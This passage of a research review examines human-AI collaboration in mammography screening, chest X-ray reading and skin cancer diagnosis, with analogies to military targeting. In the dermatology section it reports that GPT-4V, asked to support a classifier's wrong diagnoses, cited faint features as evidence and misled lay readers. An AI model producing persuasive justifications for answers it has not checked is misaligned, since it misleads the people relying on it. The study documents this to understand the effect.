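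Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study of standalone AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On 115,973 old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, the AI detected 54% of cancers and the first human reader 44%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. This is a fairer test of AI alone than ScreenTrustCAD, because the researchers knew which women later developed cancer. However, it compares the AI with one radiologist, while screening programs use two and a consensus discussion. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues concluded in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match systems with several readers.

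### Leaving low-risk images unread

AI might still decide some cases alone. Most mammograms are normal, and a system that could reliably clear the easy ones would let radiologists concentrate on the rest. In MASAI's interim analysis, only six of the 244 cancers found with AI support were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. If no one had read those women's images, the program would have missed about 2.5% of the cancers it found and avoided around two-thirds of the readings that radiologists still did with AI support.

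*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on AITIC, a Spanish trial in which 31,301 women had their images read in two ways at the same time. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk images without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every woman had ordinary double reading, her safety did not depend on the AI.

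The AI strategy reduced radiologists' work by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 15%, failing the trial's test that recalls not rise by more than a set margin. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% without the strategy and 5.5% with it, but mistakenly reports that the strategy passed this test. Both detection and recalls rose with ordinary digital mammograms and stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

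The AI in this trial could clear a woman by itself but could not recall one, so the extra recalls must have come from images that radiologists read with AI support. The result favors letting AI act alone on confident negatives. The trial did not test letting AI act alone on positives, which is the decision that resembles choosing to strike.

The largest study, PRAIM, supports the same conclusion. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged examinations to a consensus discussion and recalled 1,905 women. Twenty of those women had cancer, about one in 95, and the other 1,885 recalls were false alarms. When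 Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving all the tagged images unread, detection remained 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls fell by 15%.

An attentive reader might have found more than those 20 cancers. Radiologists in the control group, who did not see the tags, found 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the software would have tagged as normal. That is about 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert, so automation bias could explain the lower detection rate. However, the numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups were not randomly assigned.

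PRAIM's main result has the same weakness. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they used it more often for images it had tagged as normal. In the raw figures, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. After statistical adjustment for the AI's prediction and the pair of radiologists, detection was 6.7 compared with 5.7, and the AI group's recall rate became slightly lower than the control group's, at 37.4 compared with 38.3. Several further checks supported the adjustment, but the result depends more on a statistical model than a randomized trial's would. Bunk works for Vara, which makes the software.

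A more cautious arrangement keeps one radiologist on every image. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested 17 workflows on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, and the researchers simulated most of the workflows afterward. In one simulation, the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. This would have found every cancer that ordinary double reading found, with 37% less reading and 12% fewer recalls. However, this result assumes that the first radiologist would be just as careful knowing that no colleague would look.

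### Results by type of workflow

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations, published by January 2024. MASAI's interim results and ScreenTrustCAD are among them. The researchers compared AI-supported reading with the usual practice. A ratio of 1 means no difference:

| Role of the AI | Cancers detected, ratio (95% interval) | Recalls, ratio (95% interval) |
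|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Independent second reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Marks shown to the radiologist | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | no clear change |

AI triage has the best record. It kept detection steady while reducing recalls by 11% and first readings by 44% to 70%. Replacing a radiologist with an AI reader kept detection about level, but could shift work to the people who settle disagreements between readers. Only two studies tested showing the AI's marks to radiologists, which is too few to draw firm conclusions.

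Most of the 13 studies were simulations on old mammograms, which can undercount the additional cancers that AI finds. If the original radiologists cleared a mammogram that the AI flags, the woman wasn't recalled at the time, so any cancer she had may have gone unrecorded for years. The newer prospective studies avoid this problem and report larger gains in detection.

Four of the papers included an arm for AI alone, but Sossavi and colleagues left these arms out of the pooled results, reasoning that they have no direct counterpart in clinics. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether adding radiologists improves on AI alone. One of the four papers, a retrospective German study by Leibig and colleagues, supports synergy. The AI decided the cases on which it was confident and referred the rest to a radiologist. According to Eisemann and colleagues, this arrangement did better than either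 the AI or the radiologists alone. It resembles the division of labor that did well in the general experiments.

### How radiologists respond to AI findings

The benefit of a human check depends on which AI findings people accept. In the part of GEMINI that ran live, the AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine double reading had not recalled. Radiologists looked again, recalled 55 of them, and found 11 cancers that the screening program would otherwise have missed, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, where radiologists had decided against recall.

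Radiologists dismissed the other 1,290 flags. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged cases. In 54% of dismissals, the reason was that the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier ones, and in another 30% it was that the mammogram showed benign features. At this setting, the AI alone would have recalled 14.6% of women, about three times the routine rate.

Earlier images are a clear example of contextual information. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms that AI had scored as high risk in women who remained free of cancer. They rated 56 of 60 as plainly normal when they had earlier mammograms to compare, but only 35 of the other 60 when they did not. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which would have made them readier to dismiss the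 findings, but this applied to both sets. Radiologists may not keep this advantage, since developers could give an AI the earlier images too. Dembrower and colleagues say that AI-only reading should not go ahead until it takes earlier mammograms and clinical information into account.

Dismissing most AI flags can therefore be sensible. But radiologists may also dismiss too many. In ScreenTrustCAD, only the AI flagged 1,898 of the women. Consensus panels recalled 87 of them, and 19 had cancer. A follow-up analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, compared how panels treated flags from different readers:

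| Who flagged the image | Recalled | Had cancer, among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, but cancer was far more common among the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged. When both radiologists flagged an image and the AI did not, panels recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. Panels seem to have given the AI too little weight, especially when it found nothing.

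The table does not prove under-reliance, however. The 22% describes the women whom panels chose to recall. If they chose well, the 1,811 whom they dismissed may have had very few cancers. Only later diagnoses can settle this, and Dembrower and colleagues planned a follow-up to look for them. (An experiment with chest X-rays tested more directly how radiologists weigh an AI's estimate against their own.)

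Readers who can veto the AI should be expected to dismiss some real cancers along with the false alarms, and there is already some evidence that they do. In a second study from Google's work with the NHS, AI replaced the second reader and 22 human readers settled the disagreements. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, which improved specificity, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was diagnosed only later.

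Radiologists were more receptive to AI findings delivered through PRAIM's "safety net". The radiologist first read the image without help. If the radiologist judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert outlined the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. More than a third of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in that group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

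The safety net triggered an alert in only 1.5% of examinations, while GEMINI's extra review covered 12.4%. Radiologists may find it easier to take alerts seriously when they are rare and usually worth checking, though the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the images in examinations with a safety-net alert, which suggests they took the alerts seriously.

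AI advice can also persuade radiologists to abandon a correct judgment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. The radiologists did not know how many of the women had cancer, and had no earlier images or patient histories.

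| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The first two rows show the effect of prevalence. The study radiologists probably noticed that cancers were common in the set and became more likely to suspect them. This is the opposite of the tendency to miss rare targets, which is also a concern in airport security. A triage system that sends radiologists mostly high-risk images could also make them more likely to suspect cancer.

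The AI then shifted the radiologists' decisions toward its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which its makers and testers had set for ordinary screening. Across the two reading positions, radiologists withdrew a suspicion of cancer 168 times after seeing the AI's output and added one only six times. Of the 168 withdrawals, 57 were for women who had cancer. After consensus discussions, the radiologists with AI missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed without it.

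The radiologists classified 74% of images correctly without AI and 80% with it, while the AI alone classified 82% correctly. This is the familiar pattern of augmentation without synergy, in which AI makes people more accurate but the combination does not outperform the AI alone. However, these percentages count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. The AI alone missed 118 of the 379 cancers, while the radiologists without it missed 72. A clinic that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm could reasonably prefer the radiologists without AI, even though their overall accuracy was the lowest.

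## Chest X-rays: an experiment with 227 radiologists

In Stockholm, consensus panels seemed to give the AI's flags too little weight, but nobody could say how much weight the flags deserved. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers compared how much the predictions changed the radiologists' judgments with how much they should have changed them. They also showed the radiologists patient records that the AI never had, to measure how much contextual information helps.

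### How the experiment worked

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. Agarwal and colleagues had the radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and it can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

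The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition, with no explanation. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. They then used a slider to enter their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up, so the AI only gave advice.

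Radiologists vary so much in skill that comparing one group with AI to another without it would have taken a very large and expensive sample. Each participant therefore worked both with and without AI, in one of three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap was meant to let them forget the AI's earlier predictions, and those predictions had no visible influence on later readings.
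- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

The repeated readings show how the same radiologist judged the same image with and without the AI.

Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and earned a fee per case. The 33 who read every case four times were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group and were not paid. Some of the paid participants could also win a $120 bonus, and their odds improved the closer their probability estimates came to the correct answers. The bonus did not significantly change accuracy. Participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read these X-rays for real patients, so low effort is unlikely to explain the results.

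### Five specialists as a stand-in for the truth

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read all 324 cases with the clinical histories and estimate the probability of each condition. A condition counted as present if the average of the five estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists, so if they shared a mistake, a radiologist or an AI that avoided it would be marked wrong.

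The specialists were also often unsure. For the two main findings in the study, their average estimate was clearly above or below 50% in only about seven out of ten cases.

The AI's ranking depends on whose judgment is used as the standard. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when measured against the specialists, but more accurate than fewer than half of them when measured against the average opinion of the other participants. The specialists are probably the better standard, but the AI's lead is less certain than it appears from the 78% figure alone.

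When a suitable test exists, researchers can use its result as the correct answer instead of relying on opinion. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares AI models with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, and uses the results of two blood tests common in diagnosing heart trouble as the correct answer. This method would not work for most of the conditions in the Stanford cases.

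### What the AI's predictions and the clinical history changed

The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent. A radiologist who says 30% when the specialists found the condition has an error of 0.70.

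| | Distance from specialists' verdict | Distance from AI's prediction | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.226 | 0.212 | 154 |
| Change from adding AI | +0.003 | −0.040 | +6 |
| Change from adding history | −0.009 | −0.001 | +8 |

The radiologists' probabilities moved nearly a fifth closer to the AI's predictions, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' verdict (the +0.003 is indistinguishable from zero). The AI alone scored 0.85 on AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading scored 0.88, so the two together contained useful information that the radiologists did not extract.

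The clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. This is some of the most direct evidence that people hold useful information that an AI lacks, but the specialists who set the standard had also read the histories, which weakens it. A radiologist who reads them may agree with the specialists more simply because they share a source. The study's robustness checks support this suspicion. The gain from history rose to 0.014 when the standard was the average opinion of participants who had seen the histories, and vanished when it was the average opinion of participants who had not. The gain was also too small to distinguish from zero in the cases where the specialists were clearly decided.

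The AI's average effect on accuracy was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was close to zero, meaning it was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the accuracy of those who had been rightly confident that a condition was absent. Too few cases had predictions above 80% to show what happens when an AI is confident that a condition is present, which is the situation most like an AI recommending a target.

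### How radiologists combined the AI's view with their own

A person who reasoned perfectly would never do worse, on average, for seeing an extra prediction, because they could always ignore it. The radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, so they must have been making some systematic error. To identify the error, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people revise their beliefs.

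The model works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 30% is odds of 30/70, or 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence appears in patients with the condition than in patients without it. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the model is:

log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds)

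The weights *b* and *d* show how much a radiologist counts the AI's evidence and their own, respectively. For a perfect reasoner, both are 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which is a form of under-reliance.

The likelihood ratio can also be wrong. The AI and the radiologist assess the same image, so part of the AI's output reflects evidence the radiologist has already taken into account. A perfect reasoner would count only the new information, but a radiologist who treats the AI's output as independent evidence counts the shared part twice.

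Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 30%. The AI has picked up the same shadow and nothing else, and it also predicts 30%. Across all patients, a 30% prediction raises the odds from 0.18 to 0.43, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But this radiologist has already seen the shadow, so the AI adds nothing and the right answer is still 30%. Holding *d* at 1, the radiologist could end up in any of these places:

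| How the radiologist treats the AI | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that it adds nothing new | 0.43 | 30% |
| As independent, at full weight (*b* = 1) | 0.43 × 2.43 = 1.04 | 51% |
| As independent, at low weight (*b* = 0.26) | 0.43 × 1.26 = 0.54 | 35% |

The median radiologist's follow-up recommendations suggest that they considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. A radiologist with that view would recommend follow-up whenever the probability of the condition was above one-third. The radiologist in the example would not have recommended it when working alone, but would have after seeing an accurate AI that agreed with them, even at the low weight.

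Under-weighting by itself cannot do this. Suppose that the AI had instead noticed something the radiologist could not see, so that the full ratio of 2.4 was justified and the right answer was 51%. A radiologist who under-weights the AI goes only to 35%. That is too timid, but it is in the right direction, and it leads to the same follow-up that 51% would. With an even lower weight they might stay under one-third, and then their decision is simply the one they would have made without AI. Whenever under-weighted advice changes a decision, fully weighted advice would have changed it too. (The proof requires full weight on one's own evidence, and giving the AI too much weight can also do harm.)

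Treating the AI as independent can push radiologists in the wrong direction. A prediction of 30% is high for X-rays in general but may be low for X-rays with a shadow like this one. In that case the prediction should reassure the radiologist, but it makes them more worried instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this mismatch arose in 22.5% of readings, where the AI increased error by 0.042. In the 25.1% of readings where their model implied that the AI should help, error fell by 0.095. In the rest, where their model allowed either result, error rose by 0.032. Averaged over all readings, these changes nearly cancel out.

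The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists' own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The version in which radiologists treat the AI as independent fitted best by a wide margin, and it was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

The evidence for under-weighting is less solid than the evidence for double counting. In one check, when Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' stated probabilities to match how often the specialists found the condition, the weights became almost equal (0.60 and 0.64), but the version with double counting still fitted best. So some of the apparent under-weighting of the AI may reflect how radiologists use a probability scale.

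### Differences between radiologists

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict which radiologists AI would help, using data on 140 of the participants across 15 conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could noticeably change a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

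Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from AI. Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more either, although the wider review of clinical studies had found larger gains for junior clinicians. Yu and colleagues show how such a pattern can arise by chance. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of unaided cases looks weak, and then looks much improved when they return to their usual level with AI. Measuring skill and improvement on separate cases avoids this error. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between lower skill and larger gains.

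The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more than these traits. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The AI rarely made such large mistakes, but the radiologists were poor at noticing them.

A later analysis, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), did find a pattern when it considered all 227 radiologists' accuracy together with their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were better calibrated than others of equal accuracy, or less accurate than others with equal calibration. The benefit of calibration makes sense, since knowing when you are likely to be wrong helps you decide when to listen to the AI. But the effects are small, between half and three-quarters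 of a percentage point for a typical difference in either trait, and calibration alone didn't predict how much radiologists gained. Overall accuracy across the 15 conditions rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI.

Radiologists may also change how they use AI with practice, which the experiment was too short to show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected about half and others accepted almost all. Patient mortality did not change. The increase in agreement doesn't necessarily mean the radiologists became more accurate, because automation bias would also make them agree with the AI more often.

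### Who should decide each case

If radiologists combine information badly, it may be better not to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best use of the AI when its prediction determines who decides each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per case and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best assignments were:

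| Cost of a missed diagnosis | Radiologists as they behaved | Radiologists who combine evidence perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | AI alone for almost all cases | AI alone for almost all cases |
| Very high | AI alone for 49%; a radiologist for 51%, mostly without AI | AI alone for 21%; a radiologist with AI for 79% (at $10,000) |

Given the radiologists' errors in reasoning, the best system would let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and radiologists decide the rest, usually without seeing its prediction. This is much like triage in breast screening. Even where the AI's predictions helped radiologists most, the AI alone did better than the radiologists who saw them, but radiologists did better than the AI where it was unsure. Without the errors in reasoning, a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for most cases when misses are very harmful.

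This policy was calculated from the experiment's data and not tested on new patients. Radiologists who knew they were receiving only the difficult cases might read them differently, as the mammogram readers seem to have done when a high proportion of their cases were cancers.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) did test such a policy, on a different task. Online participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a first experiment to predict how accurate five arrangements would be, then ran all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability, though hiding that probability made no detectable difference to accuracy. When people had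 to decide every case, seeing the probability significantly improved their accuracy, unlike in the X-ray experiment. These participants also under-reacted to the AI. They gave its probability about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment, which explained almost all of the under-reaction.

### Newer AI and shared information

The 51% of cases that went to radiologists is a result for one system, CheXpert, which was already seven years old when Agarwal and colleagues published the latest version of their results. A more accurate classifier would probably leave fewer uncertain cases in which a radiologist does better. Developers could also give it the clinical history, which was hard to collect for training because of privacy rules and the need to review records by hand.

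The fact-checking study estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge every statement.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which better AI does not remove the problem of double counting. The effect of AI advice depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With little overlap, even people who double-count benefit from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, advice is never the best option, and the person alone does best until the AI improves enough to do better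 alone. At all three levels of overlap, the AI alone eventually does best, unless people also get better at using it.

An officer who checks an AI's target against the same drone video the AI used is in the high-overlap situation, so their agreement with the AI is weaker confirmation than it feels. Checking the target against radio intercepts or a report from troops nearby would add new information. In comments published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring proposed training people to combine evidence better, or training AI to concentrate on what its users are not already looking at. The second approach would also reduce overlap, though it might produce an AI that is less accurate by itself but more useful to the person it advises.

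## Skin cancer diagnosis: experience and wrong AI advice

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were poor at noticing the AI's large errors, but the AI made few of them. Skin cancer researchers have studied how people respond to wrong advice more directly, by making sure participants receive some. Their participants range from people with no medical training to dermatologists with more than ten years of experience, so the results also provide evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong advice.

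The best-known experiment comes from Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They recruited 302 participants from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 doctors training in dermatology and 38 general practitioners. Participants viewed dermoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of the skin, and chose one of seven diagnoses for each. A batch of 28 images contained four examples of every diagnosis. Participants diagnosed each image without help, then again with one of four kinds of help:

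- a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the growth was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had retrieved
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

When participants saw the network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing the earlier raters' choices also helped, but seeing the probability of malignancy or similar images did not. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that the form of help has to match the decision. A probability of malignancy may help a doctor decide whether to take a tissue sample, but it cannot distinguish among seven diagnoses. Participants took about three times as long to use the similar images as the seven probabilities, and many stopped looking at the images over time.

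Less experienced participants gained more, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). The least experienced group changed 26% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, compared with 15% for the most experienced. Experts gained 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues therefore suggested that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it at all. However, they inferred confidence from speed instead of asking participants, counting an answer as confident if the participant gave it faster than their own average. Only 15 participants had more than ten years of experience, so the figures for experts are imprecise.

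### Whether the doctors beat the network

In Tschandl and colleagues' main experiment, the network alone was right on 80.3% of the benchmark images, while participants who had its help were right on 77.0%. This doesn't support the statement in their abstract that good AI support improves accuracy "over that of either AI or physicians alone". Other researchers have repeated that statement as a finding about doctors who use AI, including Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*.

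That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because more than half of the benchmark images showed ordinary moles, while the participants' batches gave equal weight to all seven diagnoses. The network's average across the seven diagnoses, 77.7%, is a better match. By that measure, participants with AI did about as well as the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy.

The claim in the abstract rests on a separate calculation. For each image, the researchers averaged the votes of random groups of three to five participants with the network's probabilities. The combination was right on 81.0% of images, compared with 76.9% for the network, 73.7% for the groups and 64.8% for single participants. This is synergy, but a formula produced it by combining independent opinions, and nobody reviewed the AI's answer or made the final decision. The method also needed at least three people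 for every image.

### Planted errors

Tschandl and colleagues then gave 155 participants some deliberately wrong advice. They took images for which the network had given the correct diagnosis the highest probability, and switched the probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis ranked first. A wrong answer could therefore appear with the same high probability as a right one, and the display gave no warning. Experimenters have also planted wrong advice in simulated military strikes.

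The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with ordinary advice and fell by 6.3 points with the planted errors. Participants had diagnosed each image before seeing the advice, so the fall means that they abandoned answers they had just got right. Every experience group was vulnerable, including the 14 participants with more than ten years in the field.

Each test contained only two altered images, and the errors were artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A network's real mistakes tend to occur on unusual or poor images, where a doctor may already be wary. The planted errors were on images the network had classified correctly, so participants had less reason to be suspicious. But the wrong diagnoses were chosen at random, so they should often have looked less plausible than real mistakes, which makes it more worrying that specialists followed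 them.

### Lay people and language-model explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two more recent experiments, with more encouraging results about expertise. They tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone received correct AI advice on ten photographs and wrong advice on two. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the advice, but the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time.

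The researchers gave different participants different explanations of the AI's answer. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

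The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. They made people more likely to follow the AI but no better at judging when to follow it.

The way Xu and colleagues produced the language-model explanations helps account for this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4V each photograph with a separate classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for brief reasons supporting that diagnosis. When the classifier had mistaken an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's irregular features as signs of melanoma. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were faint or only partly present. Readers without medical training had little way to tell whether its reasons were sound.

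Even so, these explanations produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Per 100 images, they led to about four more correct answers than the bare prediction where the AI was right, and about one fewer where it was wrong. The bare prediction would be better only if an error made when the AI is wrong did at least about four times as much harm as one made when it is right. That condition is easy to meet in targeting, because following a wrong recommendation can kill civilians, while rejecting a right one may only delay a strike.

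### Primary care physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases, with no patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

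However, the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, while the lay people started near 70% and lost up to 21. The answer format may also have protected the physicians. With AI, the correct diagnosis appeared among their three answers 43.5 points more often, about twice the gain for first answers. Many physicians evidently added the AI's suggestion below their own first choice, where a wrong suggestion would not lower the main score.

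The physicians also made limited use of good advice. Xu and colleagues chose the images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, yet the physicians' first answers with AI were right only about a third of the time. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may therefore come from a general reluctance to follow the AI (under-reliance) rather than skill at spotting its errors.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This is the best evidence in the study that expertise helps, but the measure is flawed. A participant who ignored the AI but lacked the knowledge to diagnose the two or three cases with wrong advice would also count as deferential. At the physicians' unaided accuracy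 of 11.5%, most people would miss two such cases without any AI. The same flaw weakens the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

Explanations did not help the physicians as they had helped lay people. The physicians gained most from the bare prediction and least from the language model's explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant. The language model did bring their confidence more into line with their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. Explanations designed around specialists' own criteria may help more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations.

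### Why the experiments disagree about expertise

Tschandl and colleagues found that wrong AI advice misled specialists, while Xu and colleagues later found that it barely affected primary care physicians. Greater expertise cannot explain why the primary care physicians resisted the errors, because they were the less expert group. They were generalists with an average of six years in practice, while most of Tschandl and colleagues' participants had specialized in skin disease or were training to do so.

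The differences in method offer a better explanation. The specialists started with scores high enough to fall, had to choose one of seven diagnoses, and saw errors presented with as much confidence as correct answers. The physicians started with scores near the bottom, could list three diagnoses, and saw mistakes the classifier had actually made. Testing both kinds of doctor on the same cases with the same errors would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

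Confidence may also matter more than a doctor's title. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, when the network disagreed with experts' first answers, the experts switched in 54% of cases where they were unsure and 30% where they were confident. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a firm independent judgment offers some protection against wrong advice. An officer who has patrolled a neighborhood for months may have such a judgment about a building there, while one who knows only what the targeting software displays is closer to the position of the lay people, whatever their rank or training.

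### Seeing the AI's answer first

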